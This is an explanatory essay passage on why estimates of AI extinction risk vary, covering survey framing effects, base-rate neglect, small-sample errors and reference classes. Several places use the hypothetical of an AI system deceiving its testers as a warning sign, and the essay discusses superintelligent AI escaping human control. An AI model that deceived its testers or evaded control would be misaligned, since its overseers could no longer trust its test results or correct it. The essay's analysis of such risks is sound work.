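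Research on how people understand risks gives this some support. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "a 5% chance" as less likely or less risky than "1 in 20 people", although the two are equal. If 5% feels smaller than 1 in 20, people who want to express a small risk will name a higher probability when they answer in per cent. Percentages are also clumsy for tiny probabilities, since 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%. Still, the difference in how risky two equal numbers feel is modest, and much smaller than a factor of 600,000.

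Another participant in the same discussion expected the examples to matter more. The rare events on the list could have acted as anchors, and Karger describes a later test that suggests they did. When the institute removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, they were ranking the risk rather than estimating it, and their number depends mostly on where the list ends.

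The list of examples may also have confused people, because they had to compare "1 in x" figures with different denominators, which *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against.

A crossed design would separate the effect of the examples from that of the 1-in-X format. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, two answering in per cent and two in the 1-in-X format, and show the examples to one group of each pair. If the examples caused the drop, both groups that saw them would give tiny estimates. If the format caused it, both 1-in-X groups would. If the drop requires both, only the group that saw the examples and answered in the 1-in-X format would.

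Someone in the forum discussion suggested varying the examples as well. Some people would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Others would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Using new participants would remove another problem, since the institute's respondents had already answered once and some may have taken a second questionnaire full of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high. No published study appears to have tried this experiment on AI risk.

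### Which answer is better?

The survey doesn't establish either 2% or 1 in 30 million as the public's real opinion, though people who worry about AI may be tempted to choose the first and sceptics the second. Karger suspects that many people don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000 when they name a low probability. If so, most respondents had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, and the number they gave depended on the questionnaire.

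Karger guesses that examples from across the range of probabilities will make people more accurate. He tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking her to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably deadlier and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

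The example helped Rodriguez because she knew something about both lightning and stings, and they are similar enough that she could work out which was likely to kill more people. The risk from lightning isn't evidence of how likely AI is to cause extinction, so for that question the examples can only show what small probabilities look like. The sting example also raised her estimate, so examples don't always make people less worried.

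Researchers can at least learn which formats work best on questions with known answers. Karger mentioned a large experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on forecasts of low and middling probabilities. Some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others, but the data then covered only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. Even if it did, a format that improves estimates of deaths from stings might not improve estimates of an event that has never happened.

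### Are experts less affected?

Most published p(doom) figures come from people who have thought about AI far more than the institute's respondents had. The researcher who recalled the team's surprise at the public's answers thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by how the question was asked. Most of the experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

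This is plausible, but it leaves open how much less affected they are. One critic in the forum discussion imagined that switching to odds would lower the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. Both groups would then be far less affected than the public, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 4 in a million and the experts' 3% would become 3 in a million. The risk would look tiny, and the two groups would almost agree. The critic made up these factors, but no data rule them out. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the new questionnaire on experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

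In Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something comparably bad is usually 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says it is unlikely that people who answer 5% mean a much smaller chance. She argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave much higher figures. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean, and it would be odd if only the answers around 5% were confused.

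Grace also points out that the institute's result is a single, extreme observation. Even if other researchers reproduced it, they would still have to show that people's answers are more reliable after seeing examples than before. If such examples permanently lowered people's estimates, she would expect those who think about AI a lot to have come across some and become less worried. In her survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

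Her point about the high answers is persuasive. A researcher who enters 50% surely doesn't mean one chance in millions, and there were enough high answers that a widespread misunderstanding is unlikely. The argument about whole numbers is weaker. The institute's respondents did give 5% for extinction from any cause, and the same group later gave 1 in 15 million. They may not have been rounding, since 5% may have sounded small to them. The comparison between researchers who had thought more and less about the subject is hard to interpret, because people worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

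### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Grace's surveys provide direct evidence that wording affects AI researchers' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. This evidence doesn't cover estimates of how dangerous it will be, but the two are connected, because someone who expects human-level AI to arrive later should usually see less risk from it before any given date.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. For most topics, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of several wordings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the wording.

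Two wordings of one question asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of it happening by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The answers should be consistent across the two wordings, since someone who expects a 50% chance after 17 years should give at least 50% when asked about 20 years.

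Researchers who were asked for dates put the chance of arrival at 50% by about 2040, 17 years away. The answers of those who were asked for probabilities implied a 50% chance by about 2057, 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction. The cause is unclear, but anchoring is one possible explanation, because a question that mentions a date 50 years away may make a distant arrival seem more normal.

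The 17-year gap between wordings is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that year of rapid progress, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The wording can't explain this change, because it stayed almost the same. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years away, was nearer than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers have changed their minds than of what date they expect.

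The gap between the two formats doesn't always appear. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first be able to feel and perceive. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the formats. The effect of format may therefore depend on the question about AI, so researchers have to test each question separately.

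### All tasks or all occupations

A much larger gap separated the answers to two questions that AI Impacts had expected to be nearly equivalent. The combined forecast of the 1,714 researchers who answered the question about every task reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, which is 69 years later.

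The order of the dates is as puzzling as the gap between them. A job consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The two questions went to different researchers, so no one contradicted themselves. But the researchers were assigned at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held such different views about the future of AI. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

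If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused it, but they mention several differences between the questions that might have mattered. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about such a hard case may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

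Respondents may also have understood the questions differently. "Task" can suggest something short and well defined, perhaps done at a computer, while "occupation" can suggest physical work and broad responsibilities. Some respondents may have thought about when employers would actually replace their workers, although the instructions told them to consider only what would be feasible. If so, they gave different dates because they were imagining different events, and the gap is not evidence of bias.

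The date of 2116 is also less certain than it looks. It is 93 years after the survey, but the researchers who gave probabilities were usually asked about dates no more than 50 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so a date that far away depends partly on the shape of the curve. This could exaggerate the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

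AI Impacts could narrow down the causes by giving the instruction about scientific progress to half of each group, and by asking some people about all occupations without also asking them about particular jobs. It ran another survey in 2024 but has apparently not published the results. Its website still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026.

### A choice of three futures

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a dispute about wording with its panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported that the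 average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that the choice of scenarios could influence experts' answers. Even the slow scenario included considerable progress, so an expert who expected AI to more or less stand still had to choose "slow progress" anyway. The list might also have made that expectation seem too extreme to consider. The question could therefore make experts appear to expect faster progress than they do.

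One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and might have lowered the quality of the answers. The author added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard thought the phrase "best matching" did not solve the problem, because people can fully understand a set of options and still be influenced by it.

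The argument also revealed a mistake in how the institute had described the result. The experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened, rather than giving the probability of each scenario. The institute could eventually check these predictions and reward the accurate ones.

Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will recognise it, and a 40% chance of progress that is just as obviously slow. In 2030, either almost all of the panel will choose "rapid" or almost nobody will. The expert might answer 60%, the average of these two results weighted by their chances, or 100%, the more likely result. Only 60% matches the expert's probability. Another expert might feel sure what AI will be able to do in 2030, but expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. That expert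 would answer 25% without being uncertain about AI. The institute later corrected its description in the report and the announcement.

Nobody knows how far the three scenarios influenced the experts, because every expert saw the same three. A defender of the survey thought the answers showed no sign of a problem. Bouchard replied that answers to a single version of a question can't reveal this kind of influence, and pointed to the AI Impacts survey, where nobody would have noticed the 69-year gap if every researcher had answered only the question about tasks. The report's author agreed that framing matters and said the institute was building tests of it into the panel.

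## What goes wrong when likelihood is judged by resemblance?

The wording of a question can sway an estimate of AI risk partly because people have little else to go on. Without a frequency to consult, they can easily fall back on what the situation looks like. An AI system that deceives its testers looks like the opening of a disaster story, while a chatbot that helps with homework looks like ordinary software. People can turn either impression into a probability before asking how often things that look like this end in disaster.

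### Likelihood and similarity

Psychologists use the term representativeness for the shortcut of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) described it in detail in *Subjective Probability*. For example, someone who wants to know how likely it is that a certain man is a librarian compares him with their picture of a typical librarian, which takes almost no effort, and then gives the strength of the resemblance as the probability. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, call this "attribute substitution". People don't decide to make the substitution, as Yudkowsky points out, and they aren't aware of making it, because one outcome simply feels more likely to them.

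The shortcut often works, because most things resemble others of their kind. It fails when something affects the probability but not the resemblance. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a collection that Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Tversky edited, gives the example of Steve, a shy and tidy man who seems much more like a librarian than a farmer. Farmers far outnumber librarians, so there may well be more shy, tidy farmers than shy, tidy librarians. But the number of farmers doesn't affect how much Steve resembles one. How common something is in a population, before anything is known about the particular case, is called its base rate. People who judge by resemblance alone leave it out, an error known as base-rate neglect.

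In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested whether people answer a question about likelihood as if it were about resemblance. Two groups read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable student with a taste for corny puns and science fiction. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. The other group, 114 graduate students of psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

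Another 69 people, who never read about Tom, estimated how many students each field had. The fields ranked as more likely for Tom tended to have lower estimates (a correlation of −0.65). More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although by the estimates humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students also had little trust in the sketch, which supposedly came from projective tests, which infer personality from reactions to ambiguous material. They expected predictions from such tests to pick the right field only 23% of the time.

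### The engineers and the lawyers

The psychology students had to supply the base rates from their own knowledge, and they may not have thought of them. In a well-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky ruled out this explanation by stating the base rate on the form. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. These people then read five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the 100. Another 86 people read the same five descriptions but were told that the set contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

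Participants estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimates. One of the men, Jack, was a careful 45-year-old with no interest in politics who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. On average, participants gave a 50% chance that a man was an engineer when engineers were the minority, and 55% when they were the majority. The difference was statistically significant, but very small given that the base rate had more than doubled.

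Dick was described as 30, married without children, able, highly motivated and popular with his colleagues. None of this indicates whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, so participants should have answered with the base rate, 30% or 70% depending on their group. The median answer was 50% in both groups. When participants were told nothing about a man, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. They understood the base rate and could use it, but set it aside when given an uninformative description.

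### How the evidence and the base rate combine

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how much each should count. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the odds before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Dick's description is equally likely for engineers and lawyers, so its ratio is 1, and multiplying the odds by it leaves them unchanged.

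Suppose instead that a description is three times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. With 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the odds that the person is an engineer start at 30 to 70. Multiplying by three gives 90 to 70, a probability of 90/160, or about 56%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the odds start at 70 to 30 and become 210 to 30, a probability of 87.5%. Someone who considers only the description would answer 75% in both cases.

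Kahneman and Tversky didn't need to know how strongly each description pointed to an engineer, because both groups read the same text and the likelihood ratio cancels out when their odds are compared. The two groups' odds should differ only by the ratio of the starting odds, 70/30 divided by 30/70, or about 5.4. If the group told that 30% of the men were engineers gives a man a 50% chance of being one, the group told 70% should give him about 84%.

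The same arithmetic matters much more when the event is rare. If one new technology in 1,000 leads to disaster, the odds of disaster start at 1 to 999. A warning sign that is ten times as likely to appear in a technology heading for disaster as in a harmless one raises those odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Someone who went by the warning sign alone would say 91%. The sign deserves attention because it makes disaster about ten times as likely, but harmless technologies are so much more common that nearly all technologies with the sign are harmless.

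### Small samples

Resemblance is also a poor guide to how much evidence there is. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford undergraduates about a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, which hospital would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys? Of the 50 students who answered this version, 28 said the numbers would be about the same, 12 chose the larger hospital and 10 correctly chose the smaller one.

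The smaller hospital should have more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys, because chance fluctuations are larger in small samples. If each birth is as likely to be a boy as a girl, the hospital with 15 births a day should have about 55 such days a year, and the one with 45 births a day about 25. But 60% boys looks equally unlike the expected half in either hospital, so students who judged by resemblance saw no reason to choose between them.

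Trained researchers make a related mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists at professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would seldom produce. The psychologists then estimated the probability that a further group of ten people would also give a significant result. Their median answer was 85%, but the realistic answer was slightly below 50%. In a 1971 paper, Tversky and Kahneman called this a belief in the "law of small numbers". The law of large numbers guarantees that very large samples closely resemble the population they come from, and people expect small samples to resemble it too.

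The same belief makes people see patterns in chance events. During the Second World War, many Londoners thought the bombing of their city could not be random, because several bombs had fallen on some districts and none on others. Kahneman and Tversky describe a later analysis that counted the hits in small, equal areas of South London and found a distribution very close to what random bombing would produce. Random events normally form clusters, but most people don't expect them to.

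People also misjudge how strongly a sample supports a conclusion. In another experiment from the 1972 paper, participants considered two decks of cards, one mostly marked X and the other mostly marked O. They saw a sample from one deck and estimated the chance that it came from the deck with more Xs. People who saw five Xs and one O were more confident than people who saw 40 Xs and 20 Os. They judged by the proportion of Xs, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many more Xs than Os the sample contains. If two-thirds of the first deck are Xs and two-thirds of the second are Os, the small sample, with four more Xs than Os, favours the first deck by 16 to 1. The large sample, with 20 more, favours it by more than a million to 1.

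Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, describe how people give too much weight to the strength of evidence and too little to its amount. They expect this error to affect people who interpret the output of machine-learning software, but report no experiment on it. Someone reading safety tests could make the same mistake. An AI system that misbehaves in five of six runs may look more alarming than one that misbehaves in 40 of 60, but the 60-run test is much better evidence that the system tested usually misbehaves.

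### Do people really ignore base rates?

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, objected that a base rate is only relevant if the case is a random draw from the population. If you meet a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party and want to guess his job, the national figures for men's occupations are a poor guide, because deans don't invite people at random. The descriptions in the engineers-and-lawyers experiment weren't chosen at random either. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that they were, but had written them to fit the stereotype of one profession or, in Dick's case, neither. A participant who suspected this had a good reason to disregard the base rate.

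Gigerenzer and his colleagues therefore ran the experiment with 97 students in Constance and let half of them see the draw. These students saw ten sheets, three or seven marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer. They watched the experimenter fold the sheets and shake them in an urn, then drew one themselves and judged the description on it. The other half only read that the selection was random, as in the original experiment.

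When participants only read about random selection, their average estimates were 9.8 percentage points higher with many engineers than with few. When they drew the sheets themselves, the gap grew to 17.3 points. For the description of Dick, it grew from 1.2 points to 17.8. Under Bayes' rule, the average gap should have been about 28 points in both conditions, so even the students who drew the sheets fell short. Over half of them said they relied on resemblance alone or used the base rate only if the description didn't settle the matter.

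The order of the descriptions may matter too. Among students who only read about the selection, those who read Dick's description first seemed to use the base rate, while those who had already read about other men did not. Gigerenzer and his colleagues suggest a series of stereotyped sketches trains people to look for clues in hobbies and character. Each group contained only four students who read Dick's description first, so the pattern could be due to chance. But an order effect would explain why other researchers, who showed people fewer descriptions, found that people used the base rate more.

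A second experiment used a familiar subject, German football. Students learned how many games a team had won in a 34-game season and the half-time score of one of those games, then estimated the chance that the team had won that game. The problem has the same structure as the one about engineers, with the season's record as the base rate and the half-time score as the evidence. This time the students' answers were indistinguishable from those that Bayes' rule gives. Gigerenzer and his colleagues concluded that representativeness is not an all-purpose strategy, and that people's use of it depends on the subject and how researchers present the problem.

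This is a serious objection to any claim that people always neglect base rates, but it gives less reason to trust their estimates of AI risk. The students did well when they could see the random draw or had watched many similar games, but people estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe can't observe a random draw or many similar cases.

### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer also thought that experimenters made base rates needlessly hard to use by expressing them as percentages. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* (1996), he described driving to an American consulate for an HIV test and wondering what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus. The test detected 99% of infections but also gave a positive result for 0.5% of men without the virus. Few people can combine these percentages in their heads.

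He imagined 10,000 men instead. Two have the virus and will almost certainly test positive. Of the other 9,998, about 50 will also test positive. So only two of the 52 men with positive results have the virus, or about 4%. In a large study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, participants given such counts found the exact answer in about half of the cases.

Later research found a smaller benefit. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) combined twenty years of studies on these counts, which researchers call natural frequencies, in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that people solved 24% of the problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The format helps a great deal, but most answers are still wrong.

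The invented example of technology risk is also clearer as a count. Of 100,000 new technologies, 100 are heading for disaster. Suppose the warning sign appears in 50 of those 100 and in 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 4,995. Then 50 of the 5,045 technologies with the warning sign end in disaster, again about 1%. If this format were used for a real technology, a reader could easily mistake the imaginary count for data, but nobody has observed 100,000 technologies.

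### Koehler's challenge and the replications

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that psychologists had exaggerated the base rate fallacy. He argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when the base rates are reliable or learned from experience. He also objected to treating every departure from Bayes' rule as an error, because real base rates are often ambiguous and unstable, and the people making the judgement may have different assumptions or goals from the experimenter's. A reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), called his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard.

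Much of this dispute is about the word "ignore". Even the original experiment found that the base rate had an effect, though only of about five points. The experiments suggest that people often give base rates too little weight when they also have a description, by an amount that varies greatly with the task. Whether this is an error is a separate question. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank distinguish "base-rate neglect", which describes what people do, from "base-rate fallacy", which implies that they should have done otherwise.

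The 1972 experiments have held up well. *Revisiting representativeness heuristic classic paradigms* (2024) repeated nine of their problems with 623 people online and replicated eight. The status of the 1973 experiments on Tom W. and the engineers is less certain. Chan and Feldman planned to repeat them with 800 people, and a scheme that reviews studies before researchers collect the data approved the plan in May 2024 (Rahal, 2024, *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*), but they do not appear to have published results. One reviewer warned that online volunteers have often taken part in more than a thousand studies, so they may respond differently from people who are new to such puzzles. The same scheme approved a replication of the 1971 work on the law of small numbers (Syed, 2023, *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*), and its results also seem to be unpublished.

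### When nobody can supply the base rate

Each of these experiments had a known right answer or base rate, and AI risk has neither. In the engineers-and-lawyers experiment, participants read the base rate on the form. Another contributor to the 1996 exchange over Koehler's article remarked that this information "might as well come from God". In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky deliberately kept to repeatable situations in which they could calculate the right answer. They thought that people also use representativeness for unique events, such as whether a particular company will fail, but they had no right answer to compare with people's estimates of those.

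Nobody can print the base rate of AI catastrophe on a form, and the result of Bayes' rule depends heavily on it. Here is what happens to the invented technology risk when the evidence stays the same, ten times likelier if disaster is coming, and only the base rate changes:

| Base rate of disaster | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
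| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

Even with plenty of data, it can be unclear which base rate to use. Gigerenzer, for example, realised that he belonged to several groups of men with different rates of HIV infection. With AI, people disagree about whether any past cases are similar enough to provide a base rate.

The likelihood ratio is uncertain too. If an AI system deceives its testers, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely such deception is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one where developers will fix the problem. No one has observed enough cases of either kind to estimate this ratio. A person who finds the deception ominous may be judging how well it fits the story of a catastrophe, not how much more likely it is in a world heading for one.

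It is hard to show that an estimate of AI risk neglects the base rate, because a critic must propose a base rate and defend it, whether the p(doom) in question is 50% or 0.1%. Bayes' rule can still reveal the starting probability behind an estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and considers the evidence ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not, must have started from a risk of about 1.1%. If they cannot defend that starting point, they have to change it, their view of the evidence or their final estimate.

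## What can a handful of past cases say about AI?

People asked to defend a starting risk of 1.1%, or any other figure, usually point to past events. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so they use other cases, such as weapons, extinct animals, conquests and earlier scares about technology. Each comparison depends on AI resembling the past case in the respect that matters, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

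### The cases people use

People who expect the worst from AI often begin with a comparison to apes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that what happens to gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, he argued, "the fate of our species would depend on the actions of the machine superintelligence". The argument treats the gap in intelligence between humans and such machines as similar to the gap between gorillas and humans. That is reasonable if intelligence gave humans their power over gorillas. But gorillas didn't design humans or choose human goals, so the comparison is much weaker for anyone who thinks developers can choose their machines' goals.

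Some writers on AI risk cite historical conquests as evidence that a small force with a modest lead in technology and organisation can quickly defeat a far larger opponent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But he also had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population, so his own abilities explain only part of his success.

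People can use the same past case to argue for opposite views of AI risk. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A sceptic can reply that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Similarly, the industrial revolution is a precedent for upheaval on the scale that people expect from transformative AI, but it also left societies richer than before.

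Sceptics have their own favourite cases, in which the feared harm never happened. In the 1970s, leading biologists warned that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, might create dangerous new microbes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) recount in *Facts vs. Fears* that the biologists soon regretted raising the matter, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity and the public forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Laboratories now use the technique every day. However, the same biologists had also agreed on safety rules, so the alarm may have contributed to the good outcome.

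Other sceptics compare warnings about AI with fiction. When scientists warned that humans could lose control of AI, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objected that "paranoia about evil machines has swirled around popular culture for more than 200 years" (ITIF 2016). This likens the scientists' warnings to the plot of *Frankenstein* and implies that they are fiction too. But a story can resemble a real danger, and people told stories about flying machines long before anyone built one. ITIF also argued that AI was nowhere near as sophisticated as in the films, which is a proper argument about the technology, but only as it stood in 2016.

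### Which cases should count?

Any event belongs to many sets of past cases, and disasters are more frequent in some than in others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference-class problem. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, makes it easy to see how much depends on the choice. If *s* of *n* past cases ended in disaster, then

probability of disaster in the next case = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

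The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of disaster, *p*, and that before the first case every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Each safe case makes high values of *p* less likely. After *n* safe cases, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of *p* under those weights is 1/(*n* + 2). That average equals the proportion of disasters in the record after adding two imaginary cases, one disaster and one safe case.

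Here are three classes to which someone might assign AI. The counts are imaginary.

| Past cases | Disasters | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 technologies that experts feared might end civilisation | 0 | 1/12, or 8.3% |
| 100 major inventions of all kinds | 0 | 1/102, or 1% |
| 3 encounters with a more capable rival | 1 | 2/5, or 40% |

Every row uses the same arithmetic, yet the highest answer is about 40 times the lowest. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and history could still choose different rows because one thinks of AI as an invention and the other as a rival.

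With so few cases, the result also depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption. In the first row, the whole 8.3% comes from the imaginary disaster. If no aliens landed during the last ten Olympic Games, the rule gives an 8.3% chance that they will land during the next. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who devised the rule in the eighteenth century, applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests.

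Even people who agree on the reference class may disagree about what counts as one case. By 2026, the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear war that ended civilisation. Under Laplace's rule of succession, counting that period as one safe case gives a 1/3 chance of such a war in the next 81 years. Counting it as 81 safe years gives a 1/83 chance for the coming year, and applying the rule year after year gives a chance of almost 1/2 for the next 81.

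A record without extinctions is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to record one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, call this gap an "anthropic shadow". If disaster means extinction, it affects the first two rows of the table, because anyone able to count the cases was bound to find none. One remedy they discuss is to study near misses as well as disasters, since very rare events are likely to be missing from a short record.

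Estimates of better-understood risks have similar problems. Two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it escapes. According to Beard and colleagues, the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Is AI too unusual to belong to any class?

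The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting research produced the term "superforecaster", thinks that events that look unique usually belong to several classes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece's possible exit from the euro. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Tetlock argues that even the collapse of the Soviet Union can be classified this way.

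His research team used this approach in forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained volunteers to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of an event. The volunteers forecast more than 500 events, and the team won every year by a wide margin. This is good evidence that people can forecast events that seem unique, but weaker evidence that reference classes help. The training also covered other techniques, and the team succeeded partly because it selected talented forecasters, put them in groups and combined their answers well.

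Narayanan and Kapoor rank events by how unique they are. Coin tosses are the least unique, followed by car accidents, where an insurer's choice of data might change its estimate by 20%. Political upheavals are more unique, and extinction from AI is far more unique than those. Narayanan and Kapoor list three classes of past events that people have proposed comparing it to: extinctions of animals, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

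The point about those three classes is hard to dispute. Thousands of extinct species may show that extinction is common, but none of them built what replaced it. The cases of the gorillas and the Aztecs, which are not on the list, do concern a loss of control. But nobody can say how many such encounters there have been or how similar they were to one another, so we can't calculate a frequency from them either.

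A defender of reference classes could reply that several poor classes may still limit an estimate. Suppose someone is 90% sure AI belongs with the 100 inventions in the table and 10% sure it belongs with the three encounters. Their estimate should be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.9%. However they divide their confidence among the three rows, the estimate will fall between 1% and 40%. Anyone who says 0.001% or 99.99% would have to explain why none of the three classes applies.

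However, they can propose a fourth class. If AI belongs with 1,000 ordinary products, none of which caused a disaster, the lower limit drops to 0.1%. The limits hold only if the list contains every class worth considering, and there is no way to check that it does.

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, contrasts estimating the probability of extinction with guessing the population of Tanzania. Most people don't know Tanzania's population, but they know that it can't be 20 billion, and that they would have heard if the country were as tiny as Vatican City. That leaves a range from about ten thousand to a billion. The probability of extinction has no such limits and could be 50% or one in many billions.

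Even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster. Researchers have recorded more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the number of deaths follows a regular pattern in which larger attacks are rarer. titotal extended that pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, then advised readers not to take the result seriously. The data covered about three powers of ten in attack size, and the calculation extended the trend across another seven. A slight bend in the trend could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

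Giving some weight to a frightening reference class out of modesty can lead to a large overestimate. The same essay imagines Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, being asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He says 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Knowing little about an event doesn't justify putting its chance as high as 5% or near zero, and for AI there is no scientific estimate to check such guesses against.

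### Why some cases come to mind

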